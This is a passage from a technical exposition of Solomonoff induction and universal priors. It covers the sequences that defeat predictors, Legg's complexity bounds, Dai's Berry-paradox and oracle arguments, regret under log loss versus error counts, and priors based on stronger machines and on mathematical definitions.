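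W dominates every computable measure, so it keeps Solomonoff's guarantee of convergence with probability 1, but unlike M it doesn't dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Its error bound is also weaker, because it grows in proportion to the source's position on the list of hypotheses, while M's grows only with the logarithm of that position. W is no harder to defeat than M, because a halting oracle can also compute W's predictions, and we can again build the sequence by choosing the bit that is less likely under W at each step.

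## Checking how simple the defeating sequence is

Every predictor fails on some sequences. Legg proved that for each computable predictor, one such sequence takes at most a fixed number of bits more to describe than the predictor does. This makes the failure more serious than it would be if all such sequences took far longer to describe than the predictor.

### The extra bits for a computable predictor

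Legg considers predictors that output a single guess for the next bit. Take the shortest program for such a predictor and add a routine that runs it on the bits written so far, then writes the opposite of its guess. Starting from the empty string, the combined program prints the defeating sequence. The routine is the same for every predictor, so its length c is a constant, and

K(defeating sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c.

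If c is 50 bits, for example, a 10,000-bit predictor is wrong at every step on some sequence that a program of at most 10,050 bits can generate. If the predictor outputs probabilities, the routine also has to compare each one with 1/2, which makes c slightly larger.

The defeating sequence can also be much simpler than the predictor. Suppose we change Laplace's rule so that, after any string beginning with 0, it uses a million random bits stored in its program. The rule's complexity rises to about a million bits, but 101010... still defeats it, because that sequence begins with 1, so the rule never uses the stored bits.

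Legg shows that every computable sequence has a predictor that learns it and is at most a constant more complex than the sequence. This predictor counts the bits so far and runs the sequence's program to predict the next bit. Much simpler predictors can learn some complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in zeros forever, however complex the string before the zeros is.

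### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Since a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, one might hope that a short program could learn all sequences up to a high complexity. The bound on the defeating sequence rules this out. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn its own defeating sequence, so that sequence has complexity above n. The sequence's complexity is also at most K(predictor) + c, so

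K(predictor) > n − c.

A predictor that learns every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can generate must therefore be about a million bits long itself, even with unlimited data and computing time. The same argument works for measures of complexity that count time or memory, because flipping one output bit takes almost no extra time or memory.

Legg also constructs a predictor that comes close to this lower limit. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed at least k + 1 bits. It then takes the first of these, in a fixed order, whose output agrees with the data, and predicts that program's bit k + 1. If none agrees, it guesses 0.

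The wait always ends because h programs print forever. Early on, the predictor may follow a program that later stops printing. There are only finitely many such programs, so beyond some length only the endless programs are still printing. These print finitely many sequences, so a long enough initial segment of the data distinguishes the true sequence from the others. After that, the predictor makes no more errors.

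Storing h takes at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 1,021 bits for n = 1,000. The rest of the program has a fixed length. The simplest predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n therefore has complexity n, give or take a constant and a logarithmic term.

The number h takes up almost all of this predictor's length. If a program could calculate h from n, we could specify the whole predictor in about log₂ n bits, which would contradict the lower limit. The construction therefore proves that the predictor exists but doesn't show how to write it down.

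### Sequences that only complex predictors learn

The lower limit applies to predictors that learn a whole set of sequences. Legg also shows that for every n there is a single computable sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, and that the sequence's complexity is only about n plus a logarithmic term.

The proof uses a meta-predictor that stores the number of valid predictors shorter than n bits. It runs all programs shorter than n bits until that many have returned a guess for every string up to the current length. For long enough data, these are exactly the valid predictors. The meta-predictor then copies the guess of the one that has made the fewest errors so far.

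The sequence that defeats the meta-predictor defeats all of these predictors too. Suppose one of them made only ten errors in total. The meta-predictor would then always copy a predictor with at most ten errors so far, and each time that predictor would make another error. With finitely many predictors, this could happen only finitely many times, but the sequence is infinite.

Sequences of this kind are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the n-th bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that agrees with the data to predict the next bit. The result still holds if we replace 2ⁿ with any faster-growing computable function. Some sequence also defeats this predictor, but no program prints that sequence within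 the time limit, because the predictor would then learn it.

The lower limit on complexity therefore comes from sequences that nobody could generate in practice. This makes the limit a weaker practical objection to short predictors, but the short predictor above is no more practical, because its computing time at least doubles with every bit of data.

### Predictors that nobody can prove powerful

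Powerful predictors exist, but beyond some complexity no one can prove that a particular program is one. Legg proved this for any consistent set of axioms that can express statements of the form "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". For each such set of axioms, there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the axioms prove no true statement of this form, although infinitely many are true.

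The proof resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A program can check all possible proofs in turn until it finds a proof of such a statement for a given n, then output the predictor p in that statement. The program needs to contain only the axioms, the search routine and n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log₂ n. If the search succeeded, p would have a description of that length. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n has complexity at least about n, so for large n the search cannot succeed.

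Suppose the axioms and the search routine take 900 bits. For n = 2,000, the search program is about 920 bits long, which is too short to output a predictor whose complexity is near 2,000. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable axioms and reference machines. Adding axioms raises m by roughly the number of bits needed to state them.

Legg concludes that we cannot use mathematics to discover very powerful predictors, so developing them must become mainly experimental. Under the theorem, someone could still run such a predictor but would have no proof of what it can learn.

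### Two answers for Solomonoff's prior

How simple the sequence that defeats M is depends on whether its description may use a halting oracle. If it may, the sequence is very simple. One program uses the oracle to calculate M's predictions and writes the less likely bit each time, within the shrinking tolerance. The program's length is a constant that depends on the reference machine, and it can print any number of bits of the sequence.

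Without the oracle, no program compresses the first n bits of the sequence by two bits or more. M(x) is a sum that includes 2^(−length) for every minimal program that prints x, so if a program of ℓ bits printed the first n bits, their probability under M would be at least 2^(−ℓ). The construction keeps that probability below 4 · 2⁻ⁿ, so ℓ must be greater than n − 2.

The table gives the length of the shortest program that prints the first million bits of four sequences.

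| Sequence | Ordinary program | Program with a halting oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 101010... | A small constant | A small constant |
| The sequence that defeats a 10,000-bit predictor | At most 10,000 bits plus a constant | At most 10,000 bits plus a constant |
| The sequence that defeats M | At least 999,999 bits | A constant |
| Typical coin flips | About 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |

The Levin–Schnorr theorem connects this lack of compression with Martin-Löf randomness. Claus Schnorr and Leonid Levin each found a version in 1973. According to *Randomness*, Schnorr's version covered the uniform measure and Levin's covered every computable measure. Earlier attempts to define randomness by complexity had treated the beginnings of a sequence as separate strings. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) explains that Schnorr and Levin succeeded by treating them as parts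 of one infinite output. Levin also noted that the proof works if −log₂ M(x) replaces program length, which gives the definition of randomness in terms of M from the previous section.

*Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (Milovanov, 2020) restates that definition using the *randomness deficiency* of a string, the number of bits by which a computable measure's log loss on the string exceeds M's. On a random sequence the deficiency stays below some fixed number, and on any other it goes to infinity. If the measure is a fair coin, the deficiency on 101010... grows by about one bit per step, because M's total loss on that sequence never exceeds a constant. On the sequence that defeats M, the deficiency never reaches 2, so that sequence is random.

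Other measures of complexity lead to the same conclusion. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) lists several equivalent conditions, including that K of the first n bits is greater than n − c for some constant c and every n.

Therefore, no computable betting strategy can make unlimited money on the sequence at fair odds. Someone without an oracle could not tell from the data that the sequence was built to defeat M.

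### Berry's paradox

M's failure on this sequence breaks Occam's razor only if a definition can make something simple even when no program can use that definition. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that such a definition should count. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) adapts a paradox about phrases like "the smallest positive integer not definable in fewer than twelve words". This phrase has eleven words, so it seems to define a number that by its own terms it cannot define.

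Dai's version replaces definability with probability. Take any probability distribution P over the positive integers, and let x be the smallest integer with

P(x) < 1/(3↑↑↑3).

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. Some integer x must have a probability below 1/(3↑↑↑3), because no more than 3↑↑↑3 integers can each have at least that probability. The definition of x is short, so Dai argues that a truly universal distribution should give x a much higher probability. But P doesn't, whichever P we start with, so no distribution is truly universal.

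This argument against P is sound if P is computable. For example, suppose P gives each integer k the probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the threshold is 2^(−2¹⁰⁰) instead of Dai's. Then x is 2¹⁰⁰ + 1. A short program prints this number, so a universal prior gives it a reasonable probability, while P gives it almost none.

The search is harder when P is itself universal, such as when P(x) is the probability that a random program prints x and stops. A program can compute ever-better lower bounds on P(x), but it can never confirm that P(x) is below the threshold. It therefore cannot find x by searching, although a program with a halting oracle could.

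Abram Demski, who took part in the same discussion, asked whether the argument relies on the assumption that probability should depend only on description length. Dai replied with a version that assumes only that a universal prior should dominate its rivals. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let xₙ be the first object with P(xₙ) < 1/(3↑↑↑n). Define a rival distribution P′ by

P′(xₙ) = 1/3ⁿ, and P′(x) = c · P(x) for every other x,

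with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. (If one object is xₙ for several values of n, we can use the smallest.) P′ gives x₂ a probability of 1/9, while P gives it less than one in 7.6 trillion. For x₃, the figures are 1/27 and less than 1/(3↑↑↑3). The ratio of P to P′ falls towards zero, so P does not dominate P′.

This does not contradict the theorem that M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, because P′ is generally harder to compute than P. Dai places P′ at most one level above P in Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages, in which each language can define truth for the one below.

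*On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) states related theorems for specific levels of computability. No computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures, and no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. This kind of result does not hold for the lower semicomputable semimeasures, because increasing the probability of objects to which P assigns low probability requires establishing that P's estimates for them will stay low, and a program that can only approach P from below cannot determine this.

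### Replies to the Berry argument

Dai repeated the argument in 2012, in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, and several readers replied. One pointed out that a description of x has to include a description of P. If P takes a billion bits to define, this description of x is also long, and P may be right to give x a low probability. This reply applies to very complex distributions, but not to M, whose definition is short.

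Demski had earlier suggested that "the first object with P(x) below the threshold" might not be well defined, like the phrase in Berry's paradox. Dai answered that it is well defined for any particular well-defined P. The difficulty arises only when someone tries to talk about all well-defined distributions at once. Even then, the argument works against each proposed distribution.

The most direct reply was that Solomonoff's prior does not count Dai's phrase as a description, because nobody can use it to compute x. M gives more weight to sequences that short programs print, and no short program prints x. Dai agreed that M works this way, but argued that a correct version of Occam's razor should favor short definitions even if they are uncomputable. Dai added that we cannot be sure physics is computable. If it isn't, someone might build a device that finds x and shows it to us.

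Another reader asked why x "ought" to have a higher probability. No distribution can meet Dai's standard, since x is by definition an object to which P gives too little probability, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one prior over another. Dai instead concludes from it that no formal prior fully captures what people mean by simplicity. A third reader compared x to the sequence that always takes the opposite bit, and thought it best to treat such uncomputable data as random. The Levin–Schnorr theorem supports this for the sequence that defeats M, because no program can find a pattern in it to exploit.

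Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied in the 2009 discussion that Solomonoff's prior does not have to assume a computable universe. Its purpose is to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, including those used by people who reason about uncomputable things. Because of domination, a forecaster whose probabilities come from a 1,000-bit program can exceed P's probabilities by a factor of at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is negligible compared with 3↑↑↑3. Even a forecaster who is convinced that a device will print x cannot give that number a high probability without knowing which number x is.

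Dai agreed that a computable person could not beat Solomonoff's prior in a prediction game, but asked what would happen if the person could use uncomputable physics to help them think. Dai had raised a similar possibility in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), where aliens offer to sell humanity a halting oracle.

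## Scoring the defeat: errors, log loss and regret

Dai withdrew that concession twelve days later. On 10 June 2009, in the same discussion, Dai described a prediction game in which a player who says "0" every time beats Solomonoff's prior by an unlimited margin. Yudkowsky replied that under another scoring rule, no computable player could get more than a fixed number of points ahead. Both claims are true of the sequence that defeats M, because Dai counted wrong guesses and Yudkowsky added up log loss.

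### A limit on regret that holds for every sequence

Under log loss, a mixture's regret against any predictor νᵢ that it includes is at most −log₂ wᵢ on every sequence, where wᵢ is that predictor's weight. The proof uses only domination. Sterkenburg (2018) points out in *Universal Prediction* that it therefore also works for semimeasures, so it covers M.

Sterkenburg also uses the result to reinterpret mixtures. We can think of the νᵢ as competing forecasters instead of rival theories about the source of the data. Under Bayes' rule, the weights record each forecaster's past success, and nobody has to believe that any of the forecasters is right. For example, someone might use a mixture of biased coins on data in which each bit depends on the one before. None of the coins describes the source correctly, but if one of them predicts fairly well, the mixture will do almost as well.

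The growth of the regret shows whether a predictor eventually does as well per bit, on average, as a rival. Its average extra loss per bit stays constant if the regret grows in proportion to the number of bits, and shrinks to zero if the regret stays below a constant.

### Two small predictors on their defeating sequences

The mixture of "all zeros" (weight 1/4), "all ones" (1/4) and a fair coin (1/2) assigns probability 1/2 to the first bit being 1. We count a tie as a guess of 0, as before, so we write a 1. This rules out "all zeros" and raises the probability of another 1 to 3/4, so we write a 0. Only the coin is now left, so every later step is a tie and we write ones forever. The defeating sequence is 10111....

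The mixture loses one bit on the first step, two on the second and one on each later step. After n ≥ 2 steps, it has lost n + 1 bits and the coin has lost n. An adversary who picks every bit to hurt the mixture therefore makes it lose one bit more than the coin, which is the maximum regret for a weight of 1/2.

The mixture does much worse when we compare it with a predictor it does not include. Laplace's rule gives the first n bits of 10111... a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)). After 1,000 bits, its total loss is about 20 bits, while the mixture's is 1,001.

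The sequence 101010... defeats Laplace's rule. The rule gives probability 1/2 to every 1 in this sequence, and 1/3, 2/5, 3/7, 4/9 and 5/11 to the first five zeros. The product for ten bits is 1/2,772, so the rule gets all ten predictions wrong but loses 11.44 bits, only 1.44 more than the coin's 10.

That regret keeps growing, by about half a bit each time the length of the data doubles. It is 3.0 bits after 100 steps and 9.6 after a million. Laplace's rule is a mixture over all possible biases, but it spreads its weight over a continuum, so the fair coin by itself has weight zero. The limit on regret, −log₂ 0, is therefore infinite and provides no guarantee.

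### M on its defeating sequence

M does give the fair coin a positive weight, w, which is why its predictions on its defeating sequence approach 1/2. The limit on regret shows how few exceptions there can be. Take the sequence in which every bit is the one that M considers less likely, with a 1 after a tie. (Using the shrinking tolerance instead would change the totals by less than two bits.) At each step t, M gives the bit that occurs a probability pₜ of at most 1/2, so it falls behind the coin by −log₂(2pₜ) bits, which is never negative. Over all steps,

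Σₜ −log₂(2pₜ) ≤ −log₂ w.

Suppose w is 2⁻¹⁰. Then M's total loss after n bits is between n and n + 10. M can assign the bit that occurs a probability of 0.4 or less at no more than 31 steps, and 0.49 or less at no more than 343. At all other steps, M's forecast is almost the same as the coin's. Aaronson describes this as M falsely judging the bits to be random, even in the limit.

The limit on regret is small here because a fair coin has a short description. For complicated rivals, the limit may be too large to be useful. Aaronson imagines using M to predict a person and supposes that 10¹⁴ bits would describe everything of interest about a human brain, which he thinks is an underestimate. Spread over an 80-year life, that is about 40,000 bits per second. M could therefore make serious mistakes about the person throughout that life without exceeding the limit.

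### Counting wrong guesses

In Dai's game, each player guesses one bit per round. An opponent with a hypercomputer, a device that can carry out uncomputable calculations, works out M's guess each time and then reveals the other bit, so M never scores. The player who always guesses 0 scores whenever M guesses 1, and this must happen infinitely often. If M guessed only 0 from some point on, every later bit would be 1, so the sequence would be computable and M would learn to guess 1.

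The margin is about n/2 after n rounds. M's defeating sequence is random relative to a fair coin, so half of its bits are zeros in the long run. A simpler argument covers every predictor that makes definite guesses. Exactly one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right in each round, so after n rounds at least one of them has made at most n/2 errors. The predictor has made n errors on its own defeating sequence, so its regret, counted in errors, is at least n/2.

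The two scores differ so much because a guess doesn't show how close the decision was. M guesses 1 whether it gives 1 a probability of 99% or 50.001%. For the same outcome, these cases have the same error count but very different log losses.

A player who stakes one unit at even odds on M's guess in every round loses n units in n rounds. M's probabilities give each of these bets an expected gain of at most 1 − 2pₜ. This is no more than ln 2 times the regret added at that step, so if w = 2⁻¹⁰, the expected gains over the infinite game add up to at most 6.9 units. If each bet carried a fee of 0.01 units, at most 693 bets would have an expected gain larger than the fee. A player who was free to refuse the others would lose about 700 units at most, however long the game lasted. The loss is unlimited only if the player has to bet even when M gives the two sides almost equal probabilities.

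### The exchange between Dai and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky objected that the proofs about Solomonoff's prior concern probabilities, and that the most elegant ones use accumulated log scores, for which the limit on regret holds whether or not the data are computable. He granted that an uncomputable environment can defeat a decision rule. For example, if a rule repeatedly chooses between two doors, the environment can always put a tiger behind the door the rule chooses and a lady behind the other. Even always choosing the door on the right would probably do better. But Yudkowsky predicted that M's probabilities would approach 50%, so its total log score would be only finitely worse than a fair coin's. The bound above confirms this.

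Dai answered that other proofs do count errors, and quoted a paper by Hutter that bounds the number of errors M makes. Those results assume a computable data source, so they do not apply to the sequence that defeats M. Yudkowsky thought that a guarantee about probabilities should normally lead to a guarantee about decisions, and asked whether the exceptions all needed an adversary more intelligent than the predictor. He added that people adopt randomized algorithms because they assume such an adversary.

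Dai's second objection concerned the beliefs a computable person could hold. Let BB(m), a busy-beaver number, be the largest number of steps that any program of at most m bits runs before it stops. No program can compute BB(m) for every m, because it could then tell which programs never stop. Suppose a person believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The person can see that the bet is favorable without being able to calculate either number. More generally, a person may be able to prove that one action has a higher expected value than another even when neither value is computable. Dai concluded that a computable decision-maker can use an uncomputable probability distribution, which the limit on M's regret doesn't cover.

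Demski suggested calling such a distribution incompletely specified because the person's logic proves only some facts about it. Dai acknowledged that for other pairs of actions, the person might be unable to prove which was better. Choosing between those actions would require a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai did not have.

### A betting game without an adversary

Yudkowsky asked for a more natural example, and on 12 June Dai offered a sequence that was not chosen by looking at M's predictions. It consists of BB(1) ones and a 0, then BB(2) ones and a 0, then BB(4) ones and a 0, doubling m in BB(m) each time. In each round, the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A player who maximizes expected payoff should therefore bet on 0 only when the probability of a 0 is above 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

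A human who knows how the sequence is built will bet on 1 in all but the first few blocks. Betting on 0 until the next 0 appears would earn 1 but forgo 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in every round before it. After the block for BB(2ⁿ), the forgone payoffs total BB(2ⁿ⁺¹)/2¹⁰⁰, which is enormous for all but the smallest n.

Dai argued that a player using M makes infinitely many bad bets. After the block for BB(2ⁿ), some possible lengths for the next block, such as 2·BB(2ⁿ) or 3·BB(2ⁿ)² + 4, have short descriptions. Dai reasoned that if a length takes fewer than 100 bits to describe given the earlier blocks, M gives a 0 at that point a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the player bets on 0. Once n is large, the true length takes more than 100 bits to describe, so these bets all fail and the player loses 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on each.

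The doubling of the index matters for this argument. *Evolving Busy Beavers* (2025) describes Chaitin's result that determining BB(n + 1) from BB(n) takes only about log n further bits, up to a constant factor. In the sequence BB(1), BB(2), BB(3) and so on, a 100-bit description could therefore be enough to determine the next number for a very long time. But going from BB(2ⁿ) to BB(2ⁿ⁺¹) takes roughly 2ⁿ new bits, which exceeds 100 from about n = 7.

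But Dai's argument has a gap, because a continuation can have a short description given the data and still have a low probability under M. After n ones, the continuation "0" takes few bits to describe, but M gives it a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), which goes to zero. A hypothesis that breaks a pattern has to specify when it does so, which takes more bits as the data grow. M's probabilities for the tempting block lengths could fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the same reason. If they did, the bad bets would stop after finitely many blocks and the total shortfall would be finite.

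The limit on regret would hold even if the bad bets never stopped. A program of about 2ⁿ bits can calculate BB(2ⁿ) and print everything up to the end of that block, so M's total log loss by then is at most about 2ⁿ bits. A predictor that always gives 0 a probability of 2⁻¹⁰¹, and so always bets on 1, loses more than BB(2ⁿ)/2¹⁰¹ bits over the same stretch, which is far more for large n. The payoffs depend only on whether a probability is above or below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a predictor can have much better probabilities and still earn less.

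Dai expected the objection that busy-beaver numbers grow too fast for the losses to matter, and proposed a slower sequence in which each block length is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier lengths. This version does not clearly help. At most 2¹⁰⁰ numbers have prefix-free programs of 100 bits or fewer, so no block is longer than about 2¹⁰⁰, and a player who always bets on 1 earns at most about 1 per block. Always betting on 0 earns exactly 1 per block, so the game would need longer blocks to give the player a reason to prefer 1.

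### Guessing at random

Randomized guessing does help against an adversary that must fix each bit before the predictor tosses its coin. Computer scientists study this problem as part of prediction with expert advice, the subject of Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's 2006 book *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. A standard method starts with a pool of experts who each make definite guesses, and gives each expert i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to the expert's current weight, and copies that expert's guess. It then multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.

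The proof that this works closely resembles the proof for log loss:

- Let q be the probability of a wrong guess at a given step. This is the share of the total weight that belongs to experts who are wrong.
- The step multiplies the total weight by 1 − q + q·e^(−η), which is at most e^(−ηq + η²/8).
- After n steps, an expert who has made Eᵢ errors still has weight wᵢ·e^(−ηEᵢ), and the total weight is at least this large.

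Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

expected errors ≤ Eᵢ + (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ) + ηn/8.

The total is at least as large as any one of its terms, as in the earlier proof, but the weights change differently. Sterkenburg notes that Bayes' rule is the right update for log loss, while other scores need a modified rule, if they allow a guarantee of this kind at all.

With "always 0" and "always 1" as equally weighted experts and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.024, which limits the regret to 59 expected errors. The adversary can still write the bit the method is less likely to guess, which again produces 101010.... On this sequence, each expert makes 5,000 errors and the method makes about 5,029 on average. If the adversary could see the coin toss before choosing the bit, the method would make 10,000 errors.

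The table compares the predictors after 10,000 steps, each on its own defeating sequence.

| Predictor | Score | Rival | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of three hypotheses | Log loss | Fair coin | 1 bit |
| Laplace's rule | Log loss | Fair coin | 6.3 bits |
| M, if the coin's weight is 2⁻¹⁰ | Log loss | Fair coin | At most 10 bits |
| Any predictor that makes definite guesses | Errors | Better of "always 0" and "always 1" | At least 5,000 errors |
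| Randomized choice between two experts | Expected errors | Better of "always 0" and "always 1" | About 29 errors |

The order of events matters just as much for calibration, where Foster and Vohra showed that a randomizing forecaster can succeed. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin each day to decide between announcing a 49% and a 51% chance of snow. If nature picks its snowy days beforehand and it snows on half of all days, then it snows on about half of the days with each forecast. Both forecasts are off by about one percentage point. If nature instead waits for the forecast and makes it snow exactly when the forecast is 49%, both are off by 51 points. (Foster and Vohra's method also adjusts the forecasts to the record, because nature need not make it snow on half of all days.)

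Whether these guarantees are useful depends on the source of the data. The sequence that defeats M is fixed before any coins are tossed, so a player who guesses at random guesses correctly about half the time on it. For data from a fixed computable source, M already converges to the right probabilities, and randomizing its guesses would only add errors.

### Success whenever some method succeeds

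The limit on regret resembles a much older defense of induction. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will work, but argued that it will work if anything does. He compared us to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels a path with his stick. The path may lead to a precipice, but if there is any way out, he will find it by feeling his way along.

Reichenbach's method estimates the long-run frequency of ones by their frequency so far. If the frequency settles on a limit, the estimates converge to it. If it never settles, no method can find a limit, so Reichenbach concluded that his method succeeds whenever success is possible. Sterkenburg reviews the objections that infinitely many other rules also converge to the limit when there is one, and that some sequences are perfectly predictable but have no limiting frequency. An example is the sequence of one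 1, two zeros, four ones, eight zeros and so on.

Reichenbach replied that if some other method predicts such a sequence, its record of success is itself a frequency, which induction will detect. Sterkenburg doubts that Reichenbach's rule can work on the data and on other methods' records at once, but he finds the idea of following whatever has succeeded so far very powerful. A mixture does this by shifting weight to the predictors with the best records. The limit on regret makes the idea precise, because it guarantees that the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any predictor in the pool by at most a constant.

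The defense also requires the pool to contain every method that people could use. Any prediction method we could devise would plausibly run on a computer, even if the physical world is uncomputable. M's pool includes all computable predictors, so M seems to succeed whenever any usable method does. Yudkowsky's defense of Solomonoff's prior has the same structure.

Sterkenburg objects that M is not a usable method. Reichenbach wanted to justify something that people can do, and nobody can compute M's predictions. No usable method can take M's place, not even a computable approximation to M, because each has a defeating sequence on which its regret against the program that prints the sequence grows by at least one bit per step.

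Counting M as usable does not help either, because the method that predicts M's defeating sequence would then count too. In the 2009 discussion, Demski made the related point against Yudkowsky that other uncomputable distributions dominate Solomonoff's, so M is not the only one that does as well as every computable predictor.

One could question the assumption that usable methods are computable. During the 2010 football World Cup, an octopus named Paul predicted winners by choosing between two marked food containers, and Sterkenburg asks whether Paul counts as a computable prediction method. To exclude methods that rely on a physical process, one must also assume that no such process does anything uncomputable. Dai proposes that people might use uncomputable physics to help them think, which would violate this assumption.

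In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai later asked whether an AI programmed to approximate Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other agent we might build, even if we considered some of its beliefs wrong. The limit on regret does not settle this, because it applies to M and not to the approximation.

The defense does work for smaller pools. If a program can list the predictors in a pool and calculate their probabilities and weights, the mixture over them is computable. On every sequence, its log loss exceeds that of any listed predictor by at most a known constant. The program that prints the mixture's defeating sequence is never on the list.

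## Changing the hypothesis class: stronger machines and bounded ones

Adding the missing program to the list produces a new mixture, and a new sequence defeats it. A more ambitious fix is to change which hypotheses the list may contain. Admitting hypotheses that no ordinary program can calculate makes the prior more general, while keeping only programs that answer within a time limit makes it computable.

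### A halting oracle for sale

In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai uses a story to argue for more general hypotheses. Aliens tell humanity that some physical laws are uncomputable and offer to sell sealed boxes that work as halting oracles. Scientists test a sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it, and many people are ready to buy. But the AI system that protects Earth from fraud uses a universal prior over computable worlds, so it assigns halting oracles probability zero and concludes that the sample was right by chance. Dai thinks people would eventually accept the evidence, so this prior does not fully capture what we mean by induction.

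M would do better than "pure chance". Suppose the scientists ask about programs in a fixed computable order for a year, which gives 8,760 answers. A short routine can reproduce all the answers from two numbers, the number of questions and the number of programs that stop. It runs the 8,760 programs in parallel until the right number have stopped, then reports that the rest run forever. Each number takes at most 14 bits, so M's total log loss for the year is at most about 28 bits, plus a constant and a few bits to mark where each number ends, compared with 8,760 bits for a fair coin.

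However, M has no hypothesis that covers all the answers. Each of these programs is right only up to the number of questions stored in it, so M must keep shifting weight to longer programs. Its total loss grows without limit, though no faster than the logarithm of the number of questions, and it assigns probability zero to the whole infinite sequence of answers. A prior that included the oracle as a hypothesis would keep its total loss below a fixed limit. Dai's objection is therefore correct about which hypotheses M can come to accept, but M would still predict the box's answers well on average.

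### Oracle machines and machines that edit their output

We could base the prior on machines that can consult a halting oracle. Dai rejected this repair because it only moves the problem up a level. By the same diagonal argument, a prior based on any type of computer gives probability zero to a device that solves the halting problem for computers of that type. The repair also makes the predictions harder to calculate, since they require a second-level oracle.

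The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made a smaller change in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) by letting machines revise their output. The machines that define M never change a bit once they have written it. Schmidhuber calls an object formally describable if some program, which may run forever, prints it and revises each bit only finitely many times.

A prior over all such programs is very hard to approximate, because no general method can tell which programs have outputs that settle, even if the method may change its answer finitely many times. In the 2009 discussion with Dai, Demski pointed out that this prior is not limit-computable and suggested approximating part of it with a theorem prover, which would admit a program once it had proved that the program's output settles.

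Schmidhuber also defined an intermediate type of machine that may edit its output only if the new version comes later in alphabetical order, with 0 before 1. Such a machine can print the digits of Chaitin's constant Ω. A program can approach Ω from below, so the machine prints the digits of its current estimate and replaces them whenever the estimate increases. The same method prints α, the sequence that Hutter and Muchnik built to defeat M, because its bits are also the digits of a number that can be approached this way. Feeding coin flips to a universal machine of this type gives a prior that dominates M. This prior learns both Ω and α, while M predicts them little better than chance.

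The new prior is not lower semicomputable. Edits can only move the output later in the order, so a program can approach from below the probability that the output comes at or after a given string. But the probability of one particular string is the difference between two such probabilities, so its estimate can fall when one of them rises. For example, suppose the current estimate is 0.50 that the output begins with 10 or 11, and 0.20 that it begins with 11, which leaves 0.30 for 10. If the second estimate rises to 0.35 and the first stays the same, the estimate for 10 falls to 0.15.

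The estimates still settle eventually, so the prior is limit-computable. M's own next-bit predictions are also only limit-computable. Schmidhuber therefore argues in *The New AI* (2003) that anyone content with limit-computable universal priors should prefer this one to M.

The argument is sound but limited, and it can be repeated. Hutter proved in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that no limit-computable prior dominates all the others, and a halting oracle can defeat the new prior just as it defeats M.

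### Priors over mathematical definitions

Dai had earlier proposed skipping the series of oracles by basing the prior on set theory, the language in which mathematicians can define almost all their objects. A definition of l symbols, written in an alphabet of n symbols, adds n^(−l) to the probability of the object it defines. For example, a ten-symbol definition in a 20-symbol alphabet adds about one part in ten trillion. Halting oracles of every finite level have short definitions in set theory, so someone using this prior could come to accept the aliens' box.

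By 2005, Dai had found an object that the set-theoretic prior still misses, a device that can decide whether any statement of set theory is true. Tarski proved that a language of this kind cannot define its own truth, so the device has no definition and gets probability zero. Dai considered such a device very unlikely but not impossible. Calculating the prior would also require such a device, because we would have to know which object each definition describes. Dai left open whether induction cannot be formalized, nobody has found the right formalism yet, or our intuitions about induction are wrong.

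*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves related limits for priors that assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic. If such a prior gives probability 1 to every true sentence, Tarski's theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic can define it, so no machine with a halting oracle of any finite level can compute it.

A weaker requirement is that the prior give probability 1 to every sentence that follows from the standard axioms. Some limit-computable priors meet it. To construct one, we go through all sentences in order and accept each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it, which a halting oracle can decide. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. Averaging several such priors, each built from different assumptions about the data, gives probabilities that evidence can change.

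Mercier and colleagues show that no prior meeting this requirement is lower semicomputable. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a program that could approach both from below could calculate both to any accuracy. It could then go through the sentences and, for each one, accept either it or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted above zero. The accepted sentences would form a computable, complete and consistent extension of the axioms, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

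Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable priors useless for finite beings, and would like a computable prior that learns logical facts over time.

### Logical induction

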